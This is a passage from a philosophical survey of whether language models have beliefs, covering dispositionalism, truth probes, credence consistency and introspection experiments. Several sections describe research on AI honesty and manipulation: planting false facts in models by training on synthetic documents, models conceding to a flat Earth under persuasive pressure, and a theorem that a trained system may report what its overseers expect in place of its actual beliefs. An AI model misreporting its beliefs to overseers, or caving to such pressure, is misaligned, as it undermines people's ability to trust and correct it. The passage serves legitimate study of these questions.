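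He compares beliefs with personality traits. Something in an extravert's brain explains why she seeks out company, but being an extravert consists in being disposed to act, think and feel in certain ways. A creature with a completely different brain and the same dispositions would be just as extraverted. The same goes for belief, so it doesn't matter what a believer is made of or, in most cases, what its history is. Swampman could believe that it is raining, unless having the dispositions requires the right history.

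A system with no experience can't have the whole pattern. The lighthouse computer may say and infer everything that someone who believed the lamp failed at 3.10 would, but it can't feel confident or doubtful about the time. Schwitzgebel concludes that such a system is at best a borderline believer. It is borderline in the way that a person who loves parties but never starts a conversation may be a borderline extravert, even if we know everything about her, and not because it might have a belief that we can't detect.

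Other views are stricter. David Pitt thinks that believing is consciously affirming something, so on his view the computer has no beliefs. The table shows what each account implies about a system that we assume has no experience.

| Account | What a belief is | Can a system with no experience believe? |
|---|---|---|
| Representationalism | An internal state that represents something and has the right effects | Yes, if its states can have the right kind of content |
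| Behavioural dispositionalism | A tendency to act as if something were so, given one's desires | Yes, unless desires require feelings |
| Functionalism based on common sense | A state with the role that common sense gives to belief | Yes |
| Functionalism based on human psychology | A state that works as human beliefs work | Probably not, unless it is built very much like us |
| The intentional stance | A state we attribute when doing so explains behaviour best | Yes |
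| Superficialism that includes experience | A pattern of acting, thinking and feeling | At best, it is a borderline case |
| Belief as conscious affirmation | A conscious episode | No |

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that feelings belong in an account of belief. They accept that outward behaviour isn't enough, but think that adding dispositions to infer and plan deals with the usual objections. For example, a paralysed woman who can't act on her belief can still reason from it. They also argue that if an advanced alien species contacted us, we could plausibly know that the aliens had beliefs and desires while still being unsure whether they were conscious.

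Schwitzgebel includes feelings in his account of belief partly because of a case in which a woman's feelings don't fit what she says and does. She says that plaid dungarees are hideous and never wears them, but she feels secret delight, or just hears a trumpet, whenever she sees a pair. We would hesitate to say that she really believes they are hideous. He also points out that we want to know what our friends think and feel, not just what they will do.

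The case of secret delight shows that having the wrong feelings counts against having a belief, but not that having no feelings does. The woman's delight conflicts with what she says, but nothing in the lighthouse computer conflicts with its log. Schwitzgebel acknowledges that people's intuitions probably differ about beings that behave just like us but experience nothing. His better argument is that we care about other people's inner lives. That is a good reason to count feelings when we ask what a friend believes about a dress, but a weaker one when we ask what a computer believes about the time. He has no strong objection to defending, for practical reasons, a version based on behaviour alone.

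### Believing* that Paris is the capital of France

People will want to talk about what machines think, whatever philosophers decide about consciousness. Schwitzgebel suggests the term "belief*" for the pattern of belief, without any commitment about whether the system has experiences. He gives five rough criteria for when a language model has a belief*, using the claim that Paris is the capital of France as his example.

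1. The model consistently says so when asked directly. It should answer "Paris" whether someone asks for the capital of France or which city is the seat of its government.
2. It often says so when the claim is relevant to something else. If someone asks why so many embassies to France are in Paris, it should mention that Paris is the capital.
3. It rarely denies the claim, professes ignorance of it, or denies what plainly follows from it. If it believes* that Paris is on the Seine, it shouldn't say that no river runs through the French capital.
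4. It draws conclusions from the claim when they matter to what it is about to write. If a user has to deliver documents to the capitals of Spain, France and Belgium, its plan should include a stop in Paris.
5. These dispositions are fairly stable unless new evidence turns up. The model shouldn't switch to Lyon because a user asks "Are you sure?", but it should reconsider if it reads reliable reports that the government has moved.

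The criteria are deliberately vague, and a model needn't meet them perfectly, because people are inconsistent too. Schwitzgebel thought in 2025 that language models did well on common knowledge but badly on much else. He asked Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then listed manganese, iron and cobalt in order and concluded that the answer was cobalt. A model that contradicts itself within one reply doesn't have a belief* about the answer. Newer models have since replaced that one, so the example shows how to apply the criteria but may not reflect what current models can do.

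A belief* can be false. If France moved its capital to Lyon tomorrow, a model with no access to the news would still believe* that Paris was the capital, and the move would have made that belief* false. Even someone who thinks that all content comes from consciousness can accept this, because the criteria concern what the model's sentences mean, and those sentences could get their meanings from the people who use them.

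### Do language models meet the conditions?

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, ask whether language models have internal representations and stable dispositions to act. They focus on theories that explain representation in physical terms. They set aside theories that base it on experience because it is hard to say whether a machine has experiences, so their case does not answer Searle.

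Their main example is Othello-GPT, a language model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello without giving it the rules or showing it a board. On informational theories like Dretske's, a state can represent the world only if it carries information about it. To test whether the model's internal activity carried information about the board, the researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from that activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong 1.7% of the time, or about one square per board.

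The model's activity might contain information about the board that the model doesn't use. A powerful enough probe could even compute the board from the list of moves in that activity. Fodor therefore required that representations have effects. To test for these, the researchers changed the activity that seemed to record the state of a square. The model then predicted different moves, including some that were illegal on the real board, which is good evidence that it was using the record.

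Structural theories require a representation to correspond to what it represents, as a map corresponds to places. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, models trained only on text arrange colour words internally roughly by how similar the colours look to people. In another experiment, GPT-3 saw examples of north and east on small grids and could then identify south and west. Goldstein and Levinstein note that structure alone can't settle what a state represents, because different sets of things can stand in the same relations.

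Goldstein and Levinstein argue that, in teleosemantic theories, training can take the place of natural selection because it keeps the internal settings that reduce a model's errors. They don't think it matters that training, unlike random mutation, changes the settings in a direction that should help.

It is less clear what function training gives a model's states. Suppose most books give the wrong date for a battle. A state that leads a model to write that date has done what training on those books rewarded. The state is inaccurate if its function was to track when the battle happened, but accurate if its function was to track what people write. The magnets in Dretske's bacteria raised the same problem. In reply to a similar worry, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that representing the world can be a means of predicting text, as when some grasp of physics helps a model predict a physics textbook.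 That seems right when the textbook is correct. But when most books share an error, the model does not need to track the truth to predict them well. Later training that rewards correct answers gives a better reason to think the model's states are about the battle.

They also report less favourable evidence. Some models predict moves or directions well but have muddled internal maps, and Othello-GPT may rely partly on thousands of narrow rules. Still, they conclude that language models have robust internal representations and meet the conditions much more fully than a robot vacuum cleaner does.

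Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure about dispositions to act, which most theories require for belief as well as desire. An agent that writes software can break a task into parts, run tests and change its plan when they fail. We would naturally explain this by saying that the agent wants the program to work and believes a certain file has a bug. But the user sets the agent's goal, and the agent often starts each session with no memory of the last one. Its training, its developer's instructions and the user's request may also conflict.

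Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as potentially the most serious problem. If a model responds very differently after a slight change in wording, it is hard to see a single set of beliefs and desires behind its behavior. One answer is that every conversation involves a new agent, whose beliefs would last only as long as the conversation. Another is that the model has a stable aim, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says what it doesn't believe. The second answer is risky without independent evidence of what the model believes, because any inconsistency in what it says could then be taken as evidence of consistent beliefs and aims underneath. They conclude that the question is still open.

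Goldstein and Levinstein also discuss Grace Helton's view that a believer must be able to change its beliefs in response to strong evidence. They think a language model can meet this requirement, even though its internal settings usually stay fixed once training ends, because it can take account of new information within a conversation, for example by correcting an answer after reading a document. On their reply, the new information changes the model's current representation but not the knowledge stored in its settings, and the model may go back to its old answer the next day.

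### How much should we attribute to language models?

In their book manuscript *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that systems like ChatGPT have beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions, leaving the question of consciousness aside. They start from the observation that chatbots answer questions and make suggestions, rather than from a theory of belief. They argue that something that answers questions must know things and therefore believe them.

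A sceptic can reply that a talking clock answers "What time is it?" without knowing anything. Cappelen and Dever could say that the clock answers only in a loose sense, whereas a chatbot can explain its answer, correct it and use it in a plan. That difference is real, but dispositionalists and functionalists use differences of this sort to define belief, so the argument may be less independent of their theories than it first appears.

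In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) defend a more cautious position. They point out that saying a model is only multiplying matrices doesn't refute the claim that it has beliefs, since we can describe a person's brain in terms of neurons and still explain what she does by her beliefs. They think we may attribute mental states to language models when there is a plausible and undemanding account of those states, as there is for belief and desire, but they recommend more caution about demanding states such as consciousness.

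Grzankowski and colleagues don't claim that an undemanding account like Fodor's fully describes human belief. This invites the objection that their view is trivial, because if "belief" just means a state that meets Fodor's conditions, models with such states have beliefs by definition. They reply that the conditions aren't arbitrary, since they pick out a real but simple kind of mental state, called "F-belief", which human beliefs may go beyond. An opponent could accept that F-beliefs are real and help explain what models do, but still deny that they are mental.

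Shevlin compares three frameworks for thinking about language models: as mindless machines, as role-players, and as minimal cognitive agents. The role-playing framework lets us talk about a chatbot's beliefs as we talk about a character's in a novel. This helps when a chatbot says something absurd about itself, as when a version of Claude that Anthropic had running a small vending business said it would deliver goods in person wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. But we can usually explain a character's consistency by the beliefs and intentions of the actor or author. If a language model has no beliefs or intentions, something else has to explain why it can play a role so consistently while also searching the web and working with other agents.

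For this reason, Shevlin finds it appealing to regard language models as minimal agents with beliefs and desires but perhaps little else. He suggests that beliefs can vary in several ways, such as how far they respond to evidence, how widely they feed into reasoning and how much emotion they involve. People's beliefs vary in these ways too. Someone with Capgras delusion says that an impostor has replaced a close relative, but may not work out what else would follow if this were true. A language model might use its claim about Paris in far more inferences than such a patient uses his claim about his wife, but without any emotional attachment to it. Shevlin deliberately leaves open whether models have consciousness or genuine content, so he hasn't shown that they have beliefs on views that require either.

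David Chalmers has proposed the term "quasi-belief" for a similar purpose. A system has a quasi-belief that Paris is the capital of France if we can interpret it as behaving as though it believes this, whether or not it really does. He also recommends propositional interpretability, which means explaining what happens inside an AI system in terms of attitudes such as belief and desire. Finding activity related to Lyon and to capital cities wouldn't show that a model believes Lyon is the capital of France, because the model might be writing a novel about a future France governed from Lyon. Chalmers's ideal is a running log of what a system believes, wants and merely supposes.

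### Is the choice between "belief" and "belief*" only verbal?

One way to find out whether a dispute is verbal is to stop using the disputed word and see whether people still disagree. Schwitzgebel imagines a nursing robot that has stored a patient's pills in a drawer. While it is away, someone moves them. Whether we say that the robot believes or believes* that the pills are in the drawer, we can make the same predictions and give the same explanations:

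- At pill time it will go to the drawer, because that is where it takes the pills to be.
- If a nurse asks where they are, it will tell her that they are in the drawer.
- It won't order more pills, because it takes itself to have some already.
- It is wrong, because the pills are somewhere else.
- When it finds the drawer empty, it will search or ask whether anyone has moved them.

If we say that the robot has a full belief in Schwitzgebel's sense, we also say that it would feel confident on the way to the drawer and surprised when it got there, or that it might have a nagging doubt in between. This matters if we care how the robot feels, but a nurse who only wants to find the pills can ignore it.

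Schwitzgebel argues against theories that tie belief to the details of the brain. Suppose two friends act, think and feel alike about plaid dungarees, but their brains work differently. If we said one "believes" they are hideous and the other "schmelieves" it, we would need a third word for what the friends have in common, and we would use that word most of the time. The same argument seems to work against requiring conscious experience for belief. If two nursing robots behaved alike and only one was conscious, hospital staff would still want a single word for the state the robots share when both take something to be in the drawer. Schwitzgebel largely accepts this, since he predicts that people will stop pronouncing the asterisk in "belief*" and that "belief" will change its meaning, in which case we would use other words to say which robot was conscious.

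His disagreement with someone who defines belief by behaviour and inference alone is therefore close to verbal. They can agree on everything the robot does and that it feels nothing, and differ only on which similarities to people justify calling its states beliefs. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra thought that asking whether computers can think was like asking whether submarines can swim. Shevlin largely agrees, but adds that everyday words still matter to people. Someone who asks whether her AI companion understands her may not be satisfied with a technical explanation of how it works.

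Other disagreements would remain even if nobody used the word "belief" again. Searle and a follower of Millikan, for example, would still disagree about whether anything in the unconscious robot can be false in its own right. People can also disagree about whether a system with no experience could sustain the whole pattern of belief*. If feeling surprised helps people notice their mistakes and find their causes, an unconscious robot would need some other way of doing this, or its behaviour would eventually stop fitting the pattern.

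## Do language models have states that behave like beliefs?

Many accounts of belief allow an unconscious system to have beliefs if its internal states function the way beliefs do. Whether language models have such states is partly a question for experiments. These experiments don't test for consciousness, so a philosopher who thinks that only conscious beings can have beliefs could accept every result and still say that models merely have something that works like belief.

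### Four requirements

The usual ways of finding out what a person thinks work badly on a model. If we want to know whether a woman thinks rain is likelier than snow, we can offer her a choice between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it snows. A model can't collect the dollar, and it is unclear that it would care about one. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore suggest looking inside the model for a kind of tag that marks sentences as true or false and helps determine what the model writes. They set four requirements for such a tag to count as belief-like:

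1. Accuracy: it usually marks true sentences as true, at least on subjects where we would expect the model to be right.
2. Coherence: its marks fit together logically, and rewording a sentence doesn't change the mark.
3. Uniformity: it works in the same way across different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
4. Use: the model relies on it when producing text.

A tag can meet each requirement more or less fully. The accuracy requirement allows for some false beliefs. When we try to understand someone who speaks an unknown language, we start by assuming that she is right about simple things, such as whether it is raining, and only later can we discover that she is wrong about something like monetary policy. Tags unrelated to the truth also couldn't help explain why a model answers so many questions correctly.

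To see why coherence matters, suppose a model has a credence of 0.8 that the lighthouse lamp went out at 3.20 and a credence of 0.4 that it didn't. Exactly one of these claims is true, so the credences should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.2. This incoherence increases the model's penalty under the Brier score. The table compares the total penalty for the two claims with the total for a coherent pair of credences, 0.7 and 0.3.

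| Credences | Penalty if the lamp went out at 3.20 | Penalty if it didn't |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20 | 0.64 + 0.36 = 1.00 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 | 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98 |

The coherent pair is more accurate whatever happened to the lamp. The difference is small, and people's credences are often a little incoherent too. But if the model gave 0.8 to both claims, we would have no idea what it treated as true.

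Whether a model represents truth the same way across subjects matters mainly to the people studying it. A model that tagged truths about cities in one way and truths about numbers in another would still track truth. But researchers couldn't tell which claims it represented as true on a new subject without first finding out how it tagged truths there.

### How a probe reads truth

Researchers usually look for the tag with a probe, the same kind of classifier that others used to read the board in Othello-GPT. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, describe a typical method. A language model turns each word, or piece of a word, into a long list of numbers and revises the list layer by layer. The model Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, with 4,096 numbers per word at each. The researchers give the model true and false sentences such as "The city of Paris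 is in France." They record the numbers at the final full stop, by which point the model has processed the whole sentence. The probe gets these numbers and the label "true" or "false", but never the sentence itself. It then learns to calculate:

probability that the sentence is true = σ(w · h)

Here h is the list of numbers, each minus its average over the training sentences, and w is a list of weights, one for each number. The function σ turns the result into a probability. Researchers call the direction of w a "truth direction".

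The researchers then test the probe on sentences it wasn't trained on. A common measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen true sentence gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, a perfect probe gives 1, and a probe that ranks every false sentence above every true one gives 0.

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that seemed to detect truth well, but their data contained sentences like "Penguins can fly" and none like "Penguins cannot fly". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences. Collin Burns and colleagues had tried a method that didn't need sentences labelled true or false. They looked for a pattern that was coherent, for instance one in which a sentence and its negation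 came out as opposites. This method also proved fragile when Herrmann and Levinstein rephrased sentences with negations, perhaps because many things besides truth are coherent, such as what most Westerners believe.

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then found truth directions that carried over to new topics and sentence structures. But even in their work, the direction sometimes differed between affirmative and negative sentences about cities.

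Poulis and colleagues found that probes' trouble with negation depends on the layer. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones. For example, it classified "The city of Paris is not in Australia" as false. These early layers may represent whether the city and the country go together, before the word "not" has had its effect. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked well on both affirmative and negated sentences.

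More recent probes do well on simple facts. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted a truth direction to sentences about cities, Spanish–English translations and the negations of both. Across 15 models, its AUROC on 200 new statements ranged from 0.94 to 1.00. But with the threshold set so that 1% of false statements were classified as true, the typical model's probe correctly classified only half of the true ones.

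Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested five kinds of truth in a larger model: definitions, empirical facts, logic, ethics and facts within fiction. A probe trained on any one of them worked well on the others. But all five probes did little better than chance (AUROC about 0.55) when the model had changed its answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on every kind of case together did much better, so the cases share a pattern that training on a single kind didn't reveal.

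The results are worse for claims that a model has to work out. Poulis and colleagues tested sums with up to three operations and sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. Truth became clearly readable only in later layers, if at all, and probes trained on single facts carried over poorly to these claims. So the evidence for accuracy, coherence and uniformity is strongest for simple facts that a model can recall.

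It is also hard to tell which property a probe has found. Researchers can label only claims whose truth value they know, and among those claims, the true ones are nearly always also widely believed and easy to verify online. A probe trained on such labels could be detecting any of these properties, much as the frog's detector fires at both flies and pellets. Adding negations to the data separated truth from one correlated property, but separating it from the others will be harder.

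### Why reading truth doesn't show use

A probe might detect whether a statement is true from activity that has no effect on what the model writes. To find out, researchers have to change the activity and see whether the output changes, as they did with Othello-GPT. Millière and Buckner give an example from grammar, in which erasing information about singular and plural made a model worse at choosing between "is" and "are".

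Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether a statement such as "Paris is in France" was true, then altered the activity that seemed to mark it as true so that it resembled the activity for falsehoods. If this reliably makes the answers worse, the model was probably using that activity to answer.

A model's belief should also affect more than its answers about whether a claim is true. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model advising someone going out in the rain who could take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If we change the model's internal state so that it treats "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, it should recommend the newspaper instead. However, we can't always say in advance what a belief should make a model do, because someone who wants to tell the truth and someone who wants to mislead will use the same belief in opposite ways.

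Ying and colleagues tested whether truth directions affect a model's confidence in its answers. For 1,024 factual questions, they compared the model's likelihood of giving the correct answer with its likelihood of giving a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Steering the model along a direction found for one kind of truth raised the ratio of correct to wrong likelihood by about 5% on average, while steering along the general direction lowered it by about 7%. The general direction may therefore be a blend of several narrower ones that the model uses, which would make it good for detecting truth but poor for changing what the model says. The test questions were also closer to the data used to find most of the narrow directions, so the comparison somewhat favoured those directions.

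### One degree of belief behind sixteen answers

If a woman thinks rain is 60% likely, we expect that belief to affect what she says, whether she packs an umbrella and which bets she takes. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) looked for the same pattern in nine language models, without examining the models' internals. They tested whether a single number, representing a model's degree of belief, could predict its answers to many different questions about the same case.

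The researchers used 500 cases in each of three areas. The cases were about whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, who the werewolf was in Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out which of them is secretly the werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. For each case, they gave the model 16 separate prompts. Three asked in different ways how likely something was, such as that a certain player was the werewolf. The other 13 asked for decisions, such as whether to vote that player out.

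Some of these decisions were bets, such as one that gained 2 points if the player was the werewolf and lost 1 point if not. If the model's credence that the player is the werewolf is p, its expected gain is 2p − (1 − p), which is positive when p is more than one third. A model with a credence of 60% that refused the bet would forgo an expected 0.8 points. Other prompts presented the same choice by stating the one-third threshold, or by saying that missing a werewolf was twice as bad as accusing an innocent player.

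Smolin and Wilder assumed that each case has one hidden degree of belief, z, related to each yes-or-no decision by:

logit(probability of saying yes) = a + b × logit(z)

The logit of a probability p is the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). The researchers estimated a and b separately for each type of decision and required b to be positive, so that a stronger belief always made "yes" more likely. Without a restriction like this, a single number could encode almost any pattern of behaviour, and the test would be too easy to pass. The researchers then estimated z from a model's answers to some prompts and used it to predict the answers to others.

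The predictions ranked 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly for the most capable models, but were much worse for weaker ones. Using two hidden numbers instead of one didn't detectably improve them. In the best models, the answer to a simple question about how likely the event was predicted the other answers over 90% as well as all the remaining answers combined. When the prompt called the decision a bet, weaker models also tended to say yes only at higher levels of confidence, an effect that largely disappeared in the strongest models.

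The results are good evidence that capable models have a consistent view behind what they say. They are weaker evidence of belief, because a thermometer wired to sixteen devices would also do very well on the test. Its reading would predict whether the heating came on, whether an alarm rang and what a screen showed. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their findings and still deny that models have beliefs. They also tested only single decisions about yes-or-no questions, which are a small part of what believers do.

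They also found that a model's degree of belief can depend on how it happens to reason. When a model began reasoning about the same case in several different ways, the differences between these beginnings explained about half the variation in the probabilities it later gave. This somewhat supports the idea that a belief can belong to a particular conversation rather than to the model as a whole, although different conversations with the same model still tended to agree.

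### Planting false facts

Another test is to change what a model seems to believe and see how far the change spreads. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, planted 24 false facts, one at a time, in a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama. Some were plausible (a golfer had turned down a move to a rival league), some were subtly wrong (Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane), and some were absurd (gravity follows an inverse cube law).

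They compared three methods. In the first, they stated the fact in a persuasive prompt. In the second, they edited the parts of the model that seemed to store the old fact. In the third, they trained the model on 40,000 documents written to present the fact as true, such as news articles and textbook passages, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

To test whether the fact affected a model's other outputs, the researchers set tasks that depended on it without mentioning it. A model that believed people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F should use that temperature when writing code for a smart oven, or take it into account when estimating what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. Models usually passed this test when they were given the fact through prompting or training on documents. Direct editing mostly failed, often changing one consequence of the fact but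 not the others.

Facts given in a prompt held up much worse under challenge than facts from the documents. In one test, the researchers told the model that it had learned something false and should answer from first principles. In another, a second model argued with it over four turns. The prompted models often gave up the fact. Most facts from the documents held up, and some models tried to persuade the second model. The absurd facts held up less well. One model used the inverse cube law when solving physics problems but could recognise it as false when asked to criticise a passage that contained it.

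*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training models to adopt whatever facts a prompt gave them. This worked better than prompting alone, but the models still abandoned the facts when challenged over several turns.

After either prompting or training on documents, standard truth probes usually classified the false fact as true and the original fact as false. But the model stopped affirming the prompted facts when challenged, so a probe can classify a claim as true even when the model's commitment to it is shallow. A person may also reason consistently from the assumption that cakes are baked at 450°F without believing it.

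Slocum and colleagues then made the test stricter. They trained a smaller model on documents for 20 false and 20 true claims, and trained probes to separate truth from falsehood across these and 20 claims they hadn't planted. Each probe was trained on 59 claims and tested on the remaining one. The probes classified most of the planted falsehoods as false, but classified the most plausible ones as true, including all of those about events after the model's original training data ended. The model may not have disbelieved even the ones classified as false, because the documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and a probe could have responded to that difference.

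These experiments support the view that a false fact can shape how a model handles different tasks, as a false belief does for a person. The model that gave too high a temperature for baking cakes made mistakes in several tasks for the same reason. But the researchers chose this error, so the results are weaker evidence about whether the model's everyday errors affect its behavior as broadly.

### Arguing a model out of what it says

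A belief should change in response to evidence, but not whenever someone disagrees. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, chose five claims that people would hardly ever give up: the Earth is round, 2 + 2 = 4, evolution happened, people landed on the Moon, and Madrid is the capital of Spain. They challenged eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026.

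Each conversation had 20 challenges, none of which offered real evidence against the claims. Some appealed to friendship, on the grounds that partners should trust each other. Others used general scepticism, for example by getting a model to admit that its convictions were only statistical products of its training and then asking how it could be sure of anything. A model counted as giving way if it accepted the false claim or suspended judgement on the true one.

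The older models typically gave way within three to eight turns. In response to a friendly appeal, one wrote that it was putting its training aside and that the Earth is flat. The newer models resisted such appeals better and often pointed out their flaws, but sceptical arguments eventually succeeded with all of them. Sokol and colleagues conclude that the models treated even basic claims as things to defend with arguments, whereas a person who can't answer a sceptic usually keeps believing that the Earth is round.

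The study shows that such conversations happen but doesn't show that they are typical. The researchers ran each one five times and counted a model as giving way at a turn if it did so in at least one run. A model that gave way at a particular turn in only 10% of conversations would still have a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of being counted. The researchers also didn't put people through the same 20 challenges, and people sometimes end an argument by saying things they don't believe.

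It also isn't clear that the models stopped representing the Earth as round. The researchers excluded replies that openly treated the false claim as hypothetical, but a model might have treated it that way without its reply showing this. They suggest using a probe to check whether a model's internal state changes when it accepts the false claim. If the state doesn't change, the conversation would be better evidence of how readily the model agrees with people than of what it believes.

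### Can a model tell when it is wrong?

A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she says there is a 70% chance of rain. Smolin and Wilder's main test didn't measure calibration. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 60% chance of having kidney disease and makes decisions that fit that number. The model is coherent, but if only 30 patients have the disease, it is badly calibrated.

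Calibration alone doesn't show that a model is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. If 30% of a group of patients were ill, a model that gave every patient a 30% chance of illness would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't identify which patients were ill. Kevin Liu and others, cited by Poulis and colleagues, found that when truth probes of a model's internal activity disagreed with its answers, the probes were often better calibrated in uncertain cases. A model may therefore carry information about its own reliability that its answers don't reflect.

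Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, claim that models can also monitor their beliefs. Their study draws on HOT-3, one of the indicators of consciousness that Patrick Butlin and others derived from scientific theories in 2023. HOT-3 requires a system whose beliefs guide its actions and which updates those beliefs by monitoring them. The researchers treat a belief as an internal representation that arises in response to an input, and they measure how strongly it dominates competing ones. They report that external manipulation changes which belief dominates, that the dominant belief affects what the model does, and that models can report their own belief states.

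If these findings hold up, they partly meet Herrmann and Levinstein's requirement of use. But a representation that prevails over competing ones while a model writes one answer falls far short of the keeper's belief about his lamp, which lasted thirty years. Meeting HOT-3 also wouldn't show that a model is conscious, since it is only one item on the list and supports consciousness only if the theory behind it is right.

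*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), an Anthropic study of Claude models that Jack Lindsey first released in 2025, tests self-monitoring more directly. The researchers told a model that they might inject "thoughts" and asked whether it noticed any. To inject a thought, they added the pattern of activity for a concept to the model's own activity while it was working. On control trials they injected nothing. When they injected the pattern for text in capital letters, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and identified its subject. Lindsey notes that the model's more vivid descriptions, such as that the thought stood out unnaturally, may be embellishments.

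According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded at this only about 20% of the time, but they almost never reported an injection on control trials. The low rate of false alarms matters because a model that often claimed to find injected thoughts would sometimes be right by luck. Other researchers found the effect in openly available models, and a small amount of extra training raised detection to as much as 95.5%, with no false alarms.

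Models may also detect more than they report. In one experiment in *Latent Introspection* (2026), injecting a concept changed the probabilities a model assigned to possible answers, even though its answer was usually still a denial. Those probabilities also carried up to 1.66 bits of information about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected, while perfect identification would take about 3.17 bits. This resembles GY's case as Phillips understands it, in which the signal is present but too weak to produce a "yes".

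Critics suggest that the models detect only that something is odd, not whether the cause is in their own processing or in the text. *Latent Introspection* mentions work in which models that reported injections couldn't reliably distinguish them from comparable changes to the text they were reading. Another proposal is that the injection makes the text seem unusual to the model, which then infers that there was an injection. A model that identifies the injected concept has some information about what changed, but it could get this information from the injection's effect on how it processes the text.

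Even if the models do detect changes in their own activity, they aren't yet assessing their beliefs. The pattern for capital letters isn't a claim about anything, so it can't be false. Noticing it is more like noticing a ringing in your ears than finding out you were wrong about the time.

Some other experiments come closer. In one of Slocum and colleagues' tests, a reasoning model that had learned that cakes should be baked at 450°F noted that the common advice was 350°F, considered both temperatures and chose 450°F. It weighed a planted belief against other information and reached the wrong answer, much as a caretaker would if her second thermometer were also faulty. It is harder to say whether the model has the concept of error that Davidson requires. It could compare two temperatures, but asking it to reason for longer and look for contradictions rarely changed its answer.

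Haugeland's inspector would have refused to accept both temperatures and looked for the mistake. The gravity model didn't reliably do this, since it applied the inverse cube law in one setting and rejected it in another without reconciling the two. People compartmentalise too. But a defender of Haugeland could say that a person who noticed the conflict would feel bound to resolve it, and none of these experiments shows that a model would.

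### Why researchers need both behaviour and internals

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that probes can't show whether a model believes something or merely accepts it. To accept a claim, in the philosopher Michael Bratman's sense, is to treat it as settled for the purposes of some decision. A builder who thinks a beam is probably sound may still accept that it is weak when working out how to support a roof, because a mistake would be so dangerous. Acceptance can guide action, fit with other assumptions and apply across many topics, so it could meet most of Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements. Belief differs from acceptance in that it responds to evidence and doesn't change just because the stakes do.

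Some philosophers think that people's beliefs are fragmented, with different sets guiding them in different situations. If a language model's belief-like states are fragmented in the same way, a probe trained in one situation might miss the states that guide the model in others. To find out, researchers would have to observe the model's behavior across many situations while varying the evidence and the stakes.

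The planted facts illustrate the problem, because probes gave much the same reading for prompted and trained facts, and it took an argument to tell them apart. Smolin and Wilder's results count somewhat against the idea that capable models only accept things. When the researchers changed the penalties for a mistake, the models mostly changed how much confidence they needed before acting, and a single degree of belief still fitted their answers. But the stakes were only points and descriptions in a prompt, and a model might behave differently when its decisions had real consequences.

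In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that no training method that gives feedback only on behaviour can guarantee that an AI system will honestly report what it believes, even if the feedback is always correct.

Their example is a system that reports the weather from measurements of temperature, rain and wind. Its developers also want to know whether the sun was shining, but they have no record of sunshine and must judge the system's answers from the same measurements. Suppose they assume that warm, dry days are sunny, and this is true throughout training. One system might learn to give its own best guess about the sun, while another might learn to say whatever the developers would judge correct. Both would get perfect scores in training. Then, on a warm, dry day, the wind and temperature together suggest sea fog, which the developers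 wouldn't notice. The honest system says that there was no sun, and the other says that there was, although it has the same evidence of fog.

The theorem assumes that the developers' feedback can't depend directly on the fact they are asking about. It applies to "robustly capable" systems, meaning those that do the best thing for their training goal however conditions change. Both the honest system and its rival can be robustly capable, so a training method that favours neither may produce either. The theorem doesn't show that training will usually produce the rival, and it doesn't cover methods that also reward or penalise what happens inside a system.

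The proof treats a system's beliefs as its internal model of how things in its environment affect one another, so researchers can't use it to show that language models have beliefs. If the models do have beliefs, good answers in training don't show whether the answers report those beliefs. A probe might help distinguish the honest weather reporter from its rival if it could separate "the sun was shining" from "the developers would say that the sun was shining". On ordinary training days, one claim is true whenever the other is, so researchers would need cases like the foggy one to train the probe.

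## Can a system without consciousness lie or deceive?

The coastguard asks the lighthouse computer when the lamp failed. The computer answers "3.10", but the lamp failed at 3.20. He could complain that the answer was inaccurate, that the computer misled him, that it deceived him, or that it lied. These complaints presuppose different things about the computer, though they can sound like milder and harsher versions of the same one.

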